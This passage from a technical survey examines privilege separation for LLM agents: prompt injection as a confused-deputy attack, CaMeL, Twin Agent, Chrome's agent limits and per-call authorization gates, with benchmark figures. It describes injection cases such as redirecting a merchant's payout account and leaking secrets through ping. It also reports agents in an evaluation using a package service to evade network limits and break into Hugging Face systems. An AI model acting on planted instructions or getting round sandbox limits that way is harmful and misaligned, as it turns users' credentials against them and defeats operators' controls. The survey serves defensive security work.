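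Huang and colleagues also added five types of flaw to the earlier classification. In one, the kernel and a driver share a record that may contain either a number or an address, with a label showing which. If the driver changes the label, the kernel may treat a number chosen by the attacker as an address. Few of the isolation designs they reviewed check shared data at all, mainly because it is hard to work out what rules the data should obey.

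Both studies mostly tested hypothetical boundaries. V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, has a real one, designed to resist a powerful attacker. V8 keeps most of the objects that scripts use in one region of memory, called the heap sandbox, and its developers assume that an attacker can change anything there. The region therefore contains no ordinary pointers. Objects refer to each other by their distance from the start of the region, and to trusted data outside it by a position in a protected table. PHP-FPM's developers removed the pointers from their scoreboard for the same reason.

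*Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (Bars, Schloegel and Bernhard, 2025) tested this boundary with SbxBrk, a fuzzer that changes values just before trusted code reads them from the region. It found 19 security flaws. Google fixed 17 and marked two as duplicates. The total isn't comparable with ConfFuzz's results, but the findings show that a boundary can have many such flaws even when its designers expected an attack.

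Some of the 19 were of a type that ConfFuzz did not test, in which a value changes between two reads. In one, V8 copied a list into private memory before sorting it, as the second guideline recommends. But it read the list's length twice, once to decide how many items to sort and once to size the copy. If an attacker changed the length between the reads, V8 sorted past the end of the copy. To avoid this, the trusted part has to read each value once and use that reading throughout.

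Another flaw depended on how the compiler translated the code. An unoptimized build of V8 wrote a number to the untrusted region and read it back before using it, which gave an attacker time to change it. An optimized build would probably have kept the number in private storage. Bars and colleagues compared two versions of a compiler released six months apart and found that 2.84 per cent of the relevant lines of source code produced a different number of memory reads. A reviewer therefore cannot always tell from the source code which values cross the boundary.

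Unlike ConfFuzz, SbxBrk also tracks which inputs make V8 run new code and builds on those. With this feature off, ten three-day runs found no security flaws, compared with six when it was on. ConfFuzz may therefore have missed flaws that a search guided this way would find. But both tools detect only memory corruption, so they would miss a well-formed request that the trusted part should have refused.

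After finding a flaw, developers must still decide where to put the check. Hu, Sun and Olivier (2026), in *Compartmentalization-Aware Automated Program Repair*, asked language models to repair one of the flaws in Apache's module interface. In ten attempts, GPT-5 put the check in the intended place twice. Five times it put the check inside the untrusted module, where an attacker who controls the module could remove it. When they supplied information about which part was untrusted and how the false data travelled, their system chose the intended place every time. This is an early result for a single flaw, and newer models may do better without this information.

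Even in the right place, the check had limits. GPT-5 tested only whether the pointer was null. The researchers' version also rejected addresses outside the program's usable memory, using a function they assumed could recognize them. That version would still accept a usable address that led to a damaged record. Hu and colleagues also note that a range check cannot detect a number that is within the permitted range but wrong for the occasion.

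## Language-model planners and the programs that run their tool calls

Prompt injection, the usual attack on an LLM agent, exploits the agent's tool-call loop. The planner writes a tool call in an agreed format, such as a request to search the user's mail. The executor recognizes the format, runs the search and adds the result to the text the planner reads next. If the search returns an email that contains instructions, the planner may follow them, and the executor will then use the user's account to do what the email's sender wanted. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, classes this as a confused deputy attack.

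### The planner as worker and the executor as monitor

*Parallax* (2026) applies OpenSSH's design to agents directly, with the model's reasoning process as the worker and the execution engine as the monitor. The other parts also have counterparts:

| OpenSSH | LLM agent | Role in both |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | The model that reads emails, web pages and tool results | Handles hostile input and should hold no credentials |
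| Monitor | Executor | Carries out requests and has to check them |
| Table of permitted requests | Tool schema, a list of the tools and the type of each argument | Limits what the exposed part can ask for |
| Root's rights | The operator's accounts, access keys and payment details | The power an attacker wants to borrow |

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, adopt the matching threat model. They assume nothing about how the language model behaves and want the interfaces it can reach to withstand hostile use, as a kernel must withstand any system call.

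One example had no outside attacker. During OpenAI's internal evaluations, agents running with some safeguards switched off had limited direct network connections, but a shared service for fetching software packages could still make requests on their behalf. The agents used it to get around the limits and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The package service was a confused deputy that accepted overly broad requests.

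Many agents have no internal privilege boundary. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) examines agents that people install on their own computers, such as OpenClaw, and finds that every stage runs with the user's full privileges. These agents resemble the OpenSSH server before Provos and colleagues split it into privileged and unprivileged processes.

### Where the comparison breaks down

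An attacker who takes over OpenSSH's worker runs code there and chooses every byte it sends. A prompt injection gives an attacker less control, because it is only text that the model may ignore, but it requires no programming error and the attacker may only have to send an email. A forbidden request is also a less reliable sign of an attack when it comes from a language model, which can propose one by mistake. An executor that shut down each time, as OpenSSH's monitor does, would therefore be hard to use.

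A login always passes through the same stages, whereas an agent's user can ask for anything and change the task halfway. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast agents with Android apps, whose developers can list permissions in advance because each app has a fixed purpose. An agent's permissions have to come from the wording of a request, and nobody yet has a way to guarantee that they are derived correctly. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends giving the executor only the tool that the current step needs. If the agent first calculates a total and then emails it, the email tool stays unavailable during the calculation. This restores some of OpenSSH's staging if the steps themselves are sound.

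Many arguments are also free text. OpenSSH's signing request takes a short hash, but an email or a shell command can contain almost anything, and whether it breaks a rule such as "do not share sensitive data" depends on what the text means. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but not for ping, which tests whether another machine responds. Christodorescu and colleagues describe how an injected instruction could leak a secret by making ping look up a machine name that contained it.

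The executor also can't determine whose words led to a call. Chrome's browser process can identify which renderer sent a message, but a planner receives the user's request and everything else it reads as one stream of text. An executor that tracks origins can only label the planner's output as derived from all of that text, and before long every value carries every label. To avoid this, some designers keep untrusted text away from the planner.

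### Two models instead of one

In the simpler design, a single model reads untrusted content and proposes the calls, and checks outside the model provide the protection. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) uses this design, with a low-privilege planner and a gate that authorizes its actions. It confusingly calls the privileged part the "worker". *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes the opposite arrangement, in which planning is privileged and a separate, less privileged component processes tool-call results.

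Willison proposed a design of this second kind in 2023, with two language models and a controller. The *privileged* model takes instructions from the user and can call tools. The *quarantined* model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The controller is ordinary software that runs the tools and holds the data. To summarize an email:

1. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it as $VAR1.
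2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

The privileged model sees only the names of the variables. OpenSSH's monitor similarly passes on the old worker's session data without unpacking it. In this design, the quarantined model is the worker, and the planner has moved to the trusted side. Willison allows one exception, for answers that the controller can verify, such as a choice from a fixed set of categories.

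He also called his solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. A summary could also persuade the user to copy private data somewhere unsafe.

### CaMeL and the document for Bob

Two years later Debenedetti and colleagues found a further weakness in this pattern and built CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) to correct it. They described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed the system and reproduced their main example. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and explains that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. In outline, the plan is:

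```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
name     = ask_quarantined_model("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

The privileged model writes this five-line program without reading the notes, so nothing in them can add a step. But if an attacker edits the notes so that the quarantined model returns a different address, the same five lines run in the same order and send the document to the attacker. Hardy's compiler likewise performed its intended operation on a name that someone else had chosen.

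CaMeL adds a check on where each value came from:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes the plan in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan. It keeps the results in variables whose contents the privileged model does not see.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. A value derived from another inherits its labels, so the address and the document's name both carry the labels of the notes.
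4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a policy is a Python function that examines the call and its arguments and returns a decision to allow or deny it, with a reason.
5. If the policy does not allow the call, the system can ask the user to approve it.

CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, although Hardy's capabilities were references that authorized their holder to use something. A policy for sending email might require the recipient's address to come from a trusted source. The attacker's address fails this test, but so does Bob's address if it appears only in the notes. The interpreter can check whether someone other than the user could have chosen an address, but not whether the address is Bob's.

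The document's name comes from the notes too. If the policy checked only whether Bob may read the attachment, someone who edited the notes could still make the agent send him the wrong document.

### What the policies cost

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, Slack messaging, banking and travel. The benchmark also includes instructions planted in tool results to test whether they divert the agent. The June 2025 version of the paper reports that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. The 67 per cent figure in Tallam and Miller (2025), *Operationalizing CaMeL*, comes from an earlier version of the CaMeL paper.

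Reruns by other researchers have been less favourable. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted the released program and ran it on the whole benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Two groups measured the effect of the policies separately, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*:

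| Test | Model | Completed without policies | Completed with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack, 21 tasks (Zhou and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 | 5 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 6 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 17 | 5 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 4 |
| Banking, 16 tasks run three times (Garby and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

In these tests, the policies reduced task completion by far more than most of the differences between models. In real use, some of the lost tasks might still be completed, because a user could approve a blocked call. Zhou and colleagues suggest asking for such approval, since many of the tasks move data in ways that no secure policy would allow.

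The fixed plan stops many attacks without any policy. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the banking test's 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool or file that the plan for the task would never use. A few attacks still succeeded without policies. In two of these, the task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program with a branch for each tool, so the file's contents could trigger any of them. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished.

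### When one agent gives another its instructions

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, one of whom helped design CaMeL, connected three agents that each ran it without policies (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). One agent coordinated the work, one read a database and one sent messages. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, and the researchers had planted an instruction in the database.

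The planners of the coordinating agent and the database agent never received the planted text. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treated the whole request, including the planted text, as trusted instructions from its user. That planner added a second step, which emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues repaired this by giving each request two parts, an instruction that the receiving planner reads and a set of variables that it does not. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent and never with the repair. These are averages over five models, and no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. The researchers caution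 that attacks designed for a particular model might succeed more often.

### Policies, side channels and long tasks

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge the burden of writing CaMeL's policies and keeping them up to date, and warn that users who must approve too many actions will stop reading the requests. Tallam and Miller expect large organizations with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They propose shared rule libraries and three levels of risk, with the strictest checks only for actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders. They don't test these proposals on CaMeL, so it is unclear how many of the lost tasks the proposals would restore.

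*CaMeLoT* points out that it is also hard to write a policy about a whole run, such as a requirement that one action eventually follow another, because each policy judges a single call at the moment it happens.

Labels can miss information that leaks indirectly through a *side channel*. If a loop in a plan fetches a public web page a secret number of times, the page's owner can learn the number by counting the visits. Tallam and Miller describe this leak and similar ones through errors and timing. They suggest limiting such loops, or blocking state-changing calls inside them unless the user confirms.

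Garby and colleagues found more specific faults in CaMeL's tracking. When a test on secret data leads the plan to change a public variable, the interpreter marks the variable as secret. If the test leaves the variable unchanged, it keeps its public label, even though its value still reveals the test's result. They also found that untrusted text could count as trusted once inserted into a longer string, so a policy would rely on a false record of the text's origin.

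Another leak came from CaMeL retrying failed plans. The interpreter does not track the retry loop, so an attacker could learn a little from whether a policy blocked each attempt and build up a whole secret over many attempts. Peters-Gill and colleagues reply that their system avoids this leak because it does not retry, but they accept that it inherits the fault with unchanged variables.

Garby and colleagues built a replacement with machine-checked proofs about how labels spread. With its checks on, their agent completed 36 of 48 banking runs using GPT-5.2, and across three models only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. It does better partly because the planner can mark certain untrusted values as acceptable in advance. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking where values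 come from can't block that payment without also blocking the payment the user intended.

Long tasks are a more basic problem for CaMeL because it writes its plan before seeing any data. Peters-Gill and colleagues traced most of their failed tasks to this. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner has to anticipate pop-ups, failed clicks and other surprises, so the average plan grew from about 52 lines and 4 branches on AgentDojo to 213 lines and 40 branches. The agents kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models that could look at the screen as they worked.

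An attacker also has more branches to exploit. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent followed its planned branch for dismissing such notices and clicked the advertisement. They call this *branch steering*. A later paper, *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), still lists recovery from unexpected states as an open question for planners that cannot see the screen.

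### Twin Agent: short hints across the boundary

Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, let the planner adapt by passing it a small amount of untrusted information at each step. Their *Explore Agent* reads everything but cannot carry out privileged actions. Their *Safe Agent* can act but does not see the untrusted content. The Explore Agent also sees what the Safe Agent has done so far, so it needs to send only what is missing, in a hint of at most 100 or 200 characters. They express the aim as:

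minimize D(π_s(T, H, I), π(T, U, I)), subject to length(H) ≤ b

Here T is the trusted information, U the untrusted content, I the Safe Agent's history and H the hint. The function π gives the action an undefended agent would take, π_s gives the Safe Agent's action, D measures how far apart these two actions are, and b is the limit on the hint's length. The system uses a prompt to tell the Explore Agent to pass on the missing facts, rather than calculating any of these values.

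The design relies on an observation that successful injections against the newest models tend to be long. Hu and colleagues also run a prompt-injection detector on each hint, and they remind the Safe Agent that hints are untrusted. In their software-repair test, the untrusted content was a bug report that told the agent to write a secret code to a file or to delete a file. These are the main results:

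| Test and model | Design | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Two agents, no hints | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |

The comparison slightly understates CaMeL's performance, because Hu and colleagues allowed it 3 attempts at a plan instead of 10. They put CaMeL's original result with this model at about 35 per cent. Twin Agent completed 66.7 per cent of the Slack tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for the undefended agent. In the software test, Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run.

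Hu and colleagues then designed an attack against their own system. They used a language model to optimize hostile hints and planted text that made the Explore Agent copy those hints word for word every time. The Safe Agent carried out the harmful action in 11 of 232 tasks, or 4.7 per cent. When they reran those 11 tasks five times each, no attack succeeded, so the original successes seem to have depended partly on chance.

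A command that deletes a file fits easily in a hundred characters, so the limit restricts how much an attacker can say to persuade the Safe Agent, but not what the attacker can ask for. The Safe Agent usually refuses a harmful hint, whereas OpenSSH's monitor refuses a forbidden request every time. Hu and colleagues accept that their design has no formal guarantee. It may still suit work such as software repair, where the version without hints completed no tasks.

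### Chrome's limits on where an agent may go

Google's agent for Chrome uses a planner that reads web pages, so it belongs with the single-model designs. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, acknowledges that this leaves the planner inherently vulnerable to prompt injection. An agent that works across many sites where the user is logged in could also undo Site Isolation, because a hostile page could direct it to fetch data from another site. Google addresses these risks by adding checks outside the planner.

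For each task, a gating function sorts the relevant origins into two sets. The agent may read pages from *read-only* origins, and it may also click and type on *read-writable* ones. Chrome can withhold everything else from the model, including advertisements embedded in a permitted page. The gating function, which receives no web content, must approve any new origin before the planner visits it. A fixed rule restricts addresses written by the model to known public ones, since a made-up address could contain private data.

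These sets limit an agent roughly as a renderer's assigned site limits a web page. The browser process can work out a renderer's site from its own records, but deciding whether a new origin is relevant to a task takes judgement, and Google uses a language model for this. Christodorescu and colleagues object to using models this way because nobody can state or prove exactly what a model will permit. Chrome can still strictly enforce the resulting list, so a mistaken approval exposes one more site rather than the whole web.

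The sets cannot prevent a harmful action on a permitted site, such as buying the wrong item. Google therefore added the *User Alignment Critic*, a separate model that compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. The critic receives only metadata about the action, so text on a web page cannot reach it directly. But the planner has read the page, so an attacker might still influence the actions it proposes. Chrome also asks the user to confirm before the agent visits certain sensitive sites or signs in with a saved password, and the agent is meant to pause before purchases, payments and messages.

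The first release was simpler than the full design and tracked only the read-writable set. Google Cloud later listed the critic and the limits on origins again among the main protections for Chrome's "auto browse" feature. Parker gives no figures for how often attacks get past these protections. Google offers up to $20,000 to researchers who demonstrate a breach.

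## Agent frameworks: permission to use a tool is not permission for every argument

CaMeL and Chrome's agent both put a check between the planner and the action. A developer who builds an agent from a standard framework usually has to add that check. The framework is a library that sends text to the model, recognizes tool calls in the replies and runs them, so it supplies most of the executor. The developer provides the tools and credentials.

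Frameworks use *capability gating* to limit which tools the planner may name. A shop's support agent, for example, may need a tool for refunds but not one for closing accounts. Capability gating can withhold the account tool, but it cannot limit how much the agent refunds or who receives the money. *Per-call authorization* can enforce those limits because it checks, for each tool call, whether the policy allows the argument values in that context. In June 2026 Mellafe Zuvic audited the source code of three frameworks and found that all three had capability gating by default, but none had per-call authorization.

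### How a model's reply becomes a function call

The audit covered LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic read pinned versions of the public code to see whether, between the model's reply and the action, ordinary code checks the argument values against a policy and refuses the call if the check fails or cannot run.

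In LangChain's older design, a parser turns the model's reply into a record containing a tool's name and its input. LangChain looks up the name in a table of the developer's tools and runs the matching function on the input. LangGraph's newer code follows the same steps. Both usually check the form of the input before running the function. Developers can also attach callbacks, which LangChain runs at each stage, but these are for observing the agent, and their return values can't be relied on to block a tool call.

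LlamaIndex also looks up the tool's name in a table and passes the model's arguments to the function. Each tool's schema describes only the form of its arguments. If the model names a tool that doesn't exist, it gets a "not found" result and the run continues. LlamaIndex does not record the attempt as a security event.

The Stripe toolkit limits the model to a fixed list of actions and to the permissions of the API key, the secret that identifies a program to Stripe. Within those broad limits, it forwards whatever amount, currency, customer or redirect address the model supplies. The audit did not cover the software on Stripe's servers.

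### The payout account

Mellafe Zuvic's main example is an assistant that manages a merchant's payments. One of its tools changes the account that receives the merchant's income. Suppose the assistant reads a message, apparently from the finance department, that gives new account details. The model then proposes this call:

```
update_payout_account(account="acct_ATTACKER_999")
```

LangChain handles it as follows:

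1. It looks up update_payout_account and finds it among the developer's tools.
2. It checks the form of the input. The account should be a piece of text, and it is.
3. It runs the function, which uses the merchant's credentials to change the payout account.

The type check in step 2 would reject a missing account or a list of accounts. A stricter schema could require the text to start with "acct_", but the attacker's account would pass that too, because it is a real account in the correct format. The value doesn't show whose account it is, so the executor needs a separate record of the merchant's own accounts to compare it with. Without one, the executor is a confused deputy that uses the merchant's authority for whoever wrote the message.

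Mellafe Zuvic ran this example through LangChain's real code, connected to a simulated merchant system. He fixed the model's reply in advance so the test would give the same result every time. The simulated system recorded the attacker's account as the new destination. A companion test showed the same gap in LlamaIndex.

### ScopeGate's five checks

The audit also introduces ScopeGate, a gate that sits between the model and the tools. It is an ordinary program, and no language model takes part in its decisions. It applies five checks:

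1. **Scope.** The policy must list the tool. This also stops misspelled tool names and tools that the model has discovered for itself.
2. **Argument values.** If the policy restricts an argument, the value must appear in a list of permitted ones.
3. **Money ceiling.** The amount of a payment or refund must be a finite number between zero and a set maximum.
4. **Protection against repeats.** Certain actions need an *idempotency key*, an identifier that lets the receiving system recognize a repeated request and carry it out only once. The key must come from a trusted part of the application.
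5. **Default denial.** A call runs only if it passes every check, and an error inside the gate counts as a refusal.

In the payout example, the policy permits only one account, acct_MERCHANT_001. The call passes the scope check but fails the second check, so the function never runs.

The operator has to write the permitted list and keep it out of the model's reach. If the model could add accounts to the list or define the limits of its own task, a planted message that changed the account in a proposed call could also change the list, making it forgeable state like Apache's scoreboard. Mellafe Zuvic applies this rule to indirect influence too, requiring that no part of the policy derive from a model's output at any stage and that the policy stay fixed for the whole conversation. Taken literally, this forbids an operator from having a coding assistant draft the policy, even if a person reviews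 the draft.

Because the gate checks the call and not the reason for it, it also works against a model with a hidden backdoor if the backdoor acts through a governed tool. It does not stop the model from showing harmful text to a user.

In the payout example, if the list contains only the merchant's usual account, the assistant can do little with the tool except set the account to what it already was. A merchant who really changes banks needs an operator to update the policy first. Withdrawing such a tool from the agent might be simpler. Per-call checks are more useful for refunds or transfers among known accounts, where the agent has several legitimate choices and the operator can list them in advance.

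The published algorithm also checks each argument separately. It can confirm that a customer is on the list and that the amount is below the ceiling, but not that this customer ever paid that amount. The ceiling applies to each call, so a series of smaller refunds, each with its own idempotency key, could exceed it in total.

### Tests of the gate

Mellafe Zuvic tried 48 fixed ways of getting past ScopeGate. Some altered the account or tool name with different capitals, invisible characters or lookalike letters. Others supplied the wrong type of value, an odd amount or no idempotency key. The final version of ScopeGate allowed none of them.

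The tests did find a fault in an earlier version, which accepted an amount of NaN. This value, short for "not a number", represents the result of an undefined calculation, and any test of whether it is larger or smaller than another number comes out false. The two versions of the rule were, in outline:

- Earlier: refuse if amount > ceiling.
- Repaired: allow only if amount is finite and 0 ≤ amount ≤ ceiling.

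NaN is not greater than the ceiling, so the earlier rule let it through. ScopeGate was designed to deny by default, but this one comparison checked for values over the ceiling instead of values within it. The repaired rule refuses NaN because it fails the conditions for approval.

In a second test, another model, GLM-5.2, played the attacker for 40 rounds and received the gate's reason for each refusal. ScopeGate denied all 29 of its unauthorized attempts. Nine other replies were malformed, and the remaining two were harmless calls that the gate allowed. ScopeGate also did not deny any of ten legitimate calls from two cheaper models.

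These are good results for the code, but they show less about how well the gate would work in a business. Checking whether a value is on a list is simple, and the tests used policies that suited their scenarios. They also included only ten legitimate calls. If those were a random sample, zero wrong denials would be consistent with a true rate as high as one in four. One author designed the gate, wrote the attacks and ran the tests with simulated payments. He lists longer adaptive attacks, timing attacks and attempts to poison the policy through other agents as future work.

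Lists of permitted values also don't suit free text, such as the body of an email. If ScopeGate restricted the recipient but not the message, the agent could still send one customer's data to another approved address.

### How often models propose unauthorized calls

A companion benchmark measures how often such a gate would be needed. Mellafe Zuvic gave 27 models tasks containing planted instructions and recorded how often each attempted an unauthorized action. The average rate was 0.603 for 12 cheaper models that businesses might use for high-volume work, and 0.189 for 15 flagship models. The test environment blocked every real effect, so these are rates of attempts, not breaches.

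The averages hide large differences between models. GPT-4o mini made the attempt every time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. The benchmark gives no confidence interval for the gap between the two groups. Mellafe Zuvic grouped the models by price and suitability, without knowing which ones companies use.

Mistral Large's rate rose from 0.027 with a crude planted instruction to 0.459 with one that presented the harmful action as a necessary part of the user's task. Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, had a rate of only 0.040 on the latter kind of instruction in Spanish, but in a separate Spanish payment scenario it attempted the unauthorized payout in all ten trials. ScopeGate denied all ten. The model's low average would be little help to a business whose own task resembles that scenario.

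*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, March 2026) reported higher rates. Most earlier benchmarks used simplified tools written for the test, but Zhang and colleagues connected agents to ten real tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agents find and call tools that other programs provide. The servers offered 122 tools for managing cloud computers, databases, email, files and source code. They ran in a container that the researchers could reset after an attack caused damage, though some worked with real cloud services outside it.

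A language model wrote 100 ordinary requests, which needed 5.67 tools on average, and 50 malicious ones. It then rewrote each malicious request with a plausible reason for making it. The researchers paired every ordinary request with five malicious ones chosen at random, which gave 500 cases for each model in each of two modes. In the first mode, the agent chose each tool after seeing the previous result. In the other, it wrote a complete plan before starting. The attacks succeeded at these rates:

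| Model | Choosing step by step | Planning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

The overall average was 84.8 per cent. Making a plan first helped three of the four models, but far less than it does in CaMeL, because here the plan only guided the model, which still read the planted text. The models were more cautious about severe actions, such as destroying data, and often asked for confirmation before irreversible ones.

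Zhang and colleagues suggest that more capable models are easier to manipulate because they follow complex instructions better. Four models are too few to establish this, and Mellafe Zuvic's flagships did better on average than his cheaper models. The rates in the two studies aren't directly comparable because the attacks and tasks differed, and developers have since released stronger models. Zhang and colleagues tested the models without any added defence, so their results show how little protection the models' own judgement gave. They don't show how many of the attacks a gate would have stopped.

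### The case for leaving authorization to the developer

A framework's developers can reasonably say that authorization is not their job, because they cannot know how it will be used. LangChain's developers cannot know which accounts belong to a merchant, how large a refund the shop allows or whether an agent handles real money. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* also distinguishes a framework, where the developer who imports the library decides what privileges the finished program has, from an agent that arrives complete. Under LangChain's *Security policy*, application developers should give an agent only the permissions it needs and assume that it may use its credentials in any way those permissions allow. If a database password permits deletion, for instance, the developer should expect the model to delete data.

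This is sound advice, but permissions are often too coarse to express the rule that matters. For example, a key that allows refunds usually allows incorrect ones too. Mellafe Zuvic accepts that developers are responsible for the check, and he presents his findings as candidates for hardening rather than as vulnerabilities. He objects to how the frameworks behave when a developer does nothing. A framework can't supply the list of accounts, but it could block a tool that moves money until the developer has supplied one. This would mean more work for everyone who builds a harmless prototype.

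The frameworks offer optional controls. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes code that pauses calls to tools on a developer's list until a person approves, edits or rejects the calls. Tools not on the list run without a pause. The developer can also write a function that determines from a call's arguments whether a person needs to see it.

With a well-written function, this comes close to per-call authorization, but it does not always fail closed. LangChain runs the function again after the reviewer has answered. If the second result is that the call needs no review, the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected the call. This could happen with a function that compares a payment with the remaining budget, if somebody topped up the budget between the two runs. LangChain therefore tells developers that the function must always return the same result for the same call.

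In LlamaIndex, a tool's developer writes the confirmation step inside the tool. In the example in LlamaIndex's *Human in the loop*, the prompt is only "Are you sure you want to proceed?", which is enough because the example's tool takes no arguments from the model. A developer who copied the prompt into a payment tool would have to add the amount and the recipient. Otherwise, the person approving the call would not see how much it would pay or to whom.

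Like the audited frameworks, Microsoft's agent framework runs all tools without user approval unless the developer requires it. Microsoft warns developers about this default and recommends approval for actions that have side effects or cannot be undone. According to Microsoft's *Securing MCP*, MCP also has no built-in policy check before a call runs, and the company is developing an open-source toolkit to add one.

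### Stripe's checks on its own servers

Stripe strongly recommends giving its toolkit a key with restricted permissions, which determine the tools available to the model. A developer can also configure which account the toolkit acts for, so the model doesn't have to supply it. Chrome similarly fixes the site of a cookie manager in advance.

Stripe does more checking on its own servers, where neither the model nor the developer's program can skip it. Its hosted MCP server has a general tool, stripe_api_write, that can create a refund, update a customer or do many other things. A rule based on the tool's name would treat all of these alike. According to Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the need for confirmation "depends on the action, not only the tool name". A person who has connected an agent to their own Stripe login must approve a refund in Stripe's dashboard, but not an update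 to a customer's record. Sending money also needs approval, but Stripe's list shows no such requirement for setting up a new recipient, so whoever approves the transfer has to notice if the recipient is wrong.

Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* explains how administrators can add their own rules to block an action or hold it for a reviewer, based on conditions such as the amount, who requested it or how many requests have arrived. The rules can also require approval for changes to the rules, which helps prevent an agent from changing the policy on its own.

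According to Stripe's *API keys*, an owner can tag a key as belonging to an agent, and approval rules then apply to it automatically. Stripe set December 2026 as the date when its MCP server would start rejecting full-access keys and untagged restricted keys. Stripe lists default rules for refunds, payouts and other outgoing payments. The list does not include a change of bank account, the closest match to Mellafe Zuvic's example, although Stripe elsewhere describes the defaults as including changes to account configuration. An administrator can add a rule for bank account changes.

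### An audit of agents that arrive complete

People who install a ready-made agent such as OpenClaw do not write its permission checks, so the argument about developers' responsibility doesn't apply to them. They depend on the program's own checks, which have often failed. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, a June 2026 paper from the University at Buffalo, collects 602 security advisories that the OpenClaw project issued in three and a half months and recovers the flawed source code for 446 of them. The largest class was authorization bypass, with 77 advisories. Another 31 concerned file paths that led outside the permitted folder, and 30 concerned injected commands.

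A gate like ScopeGate is part of the same kind of code, and its threat model assumes the surrounding program is sound. The Buffalo researchers describe ways this assumption can fail. A program may check permission only after the action has begun, or run a plug-in's setup code before the check. Some flaws don't require the model to propose anything dangerous. In one, the agent copied a folder's name into the model's trusted instructions, so anyone who could name a folder could add to those instructions.

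The researchers then tested whether static analysis could find such flaws. They wrote new rules for two existing tools, Semgrep and CodeQL, using only the 229 advisories published before April 2026, and tried them once on the 217 later ones:

| Tool | Later flaws found with standard rules | With the new rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

The standard rules did badly because they were written for ordinary web applications. The test is lenient, since it counts a flaw as found if the tool flags anything in a file that the repair later changed. The new rules also raise many false alarms. On the current OpenClaw code, they produced about 3,500 warnings with each tool. One reviewer examined 25 warnings from each, and only three in each sample matched the flaw that the rule described, a precision of 12 per cent. The study covered only flaws in OpenClaw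 that its developers had already disclosed.

The rules worked best on flaws with a recognizable pattern, such as a file operation that doesn't check the path. They found at most half of the 16 flaws in which a list of forbidden values was missing an entry. Such code looks correct unless you already know what the list should contain.

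## Tool servers that act with more authority than the person asking

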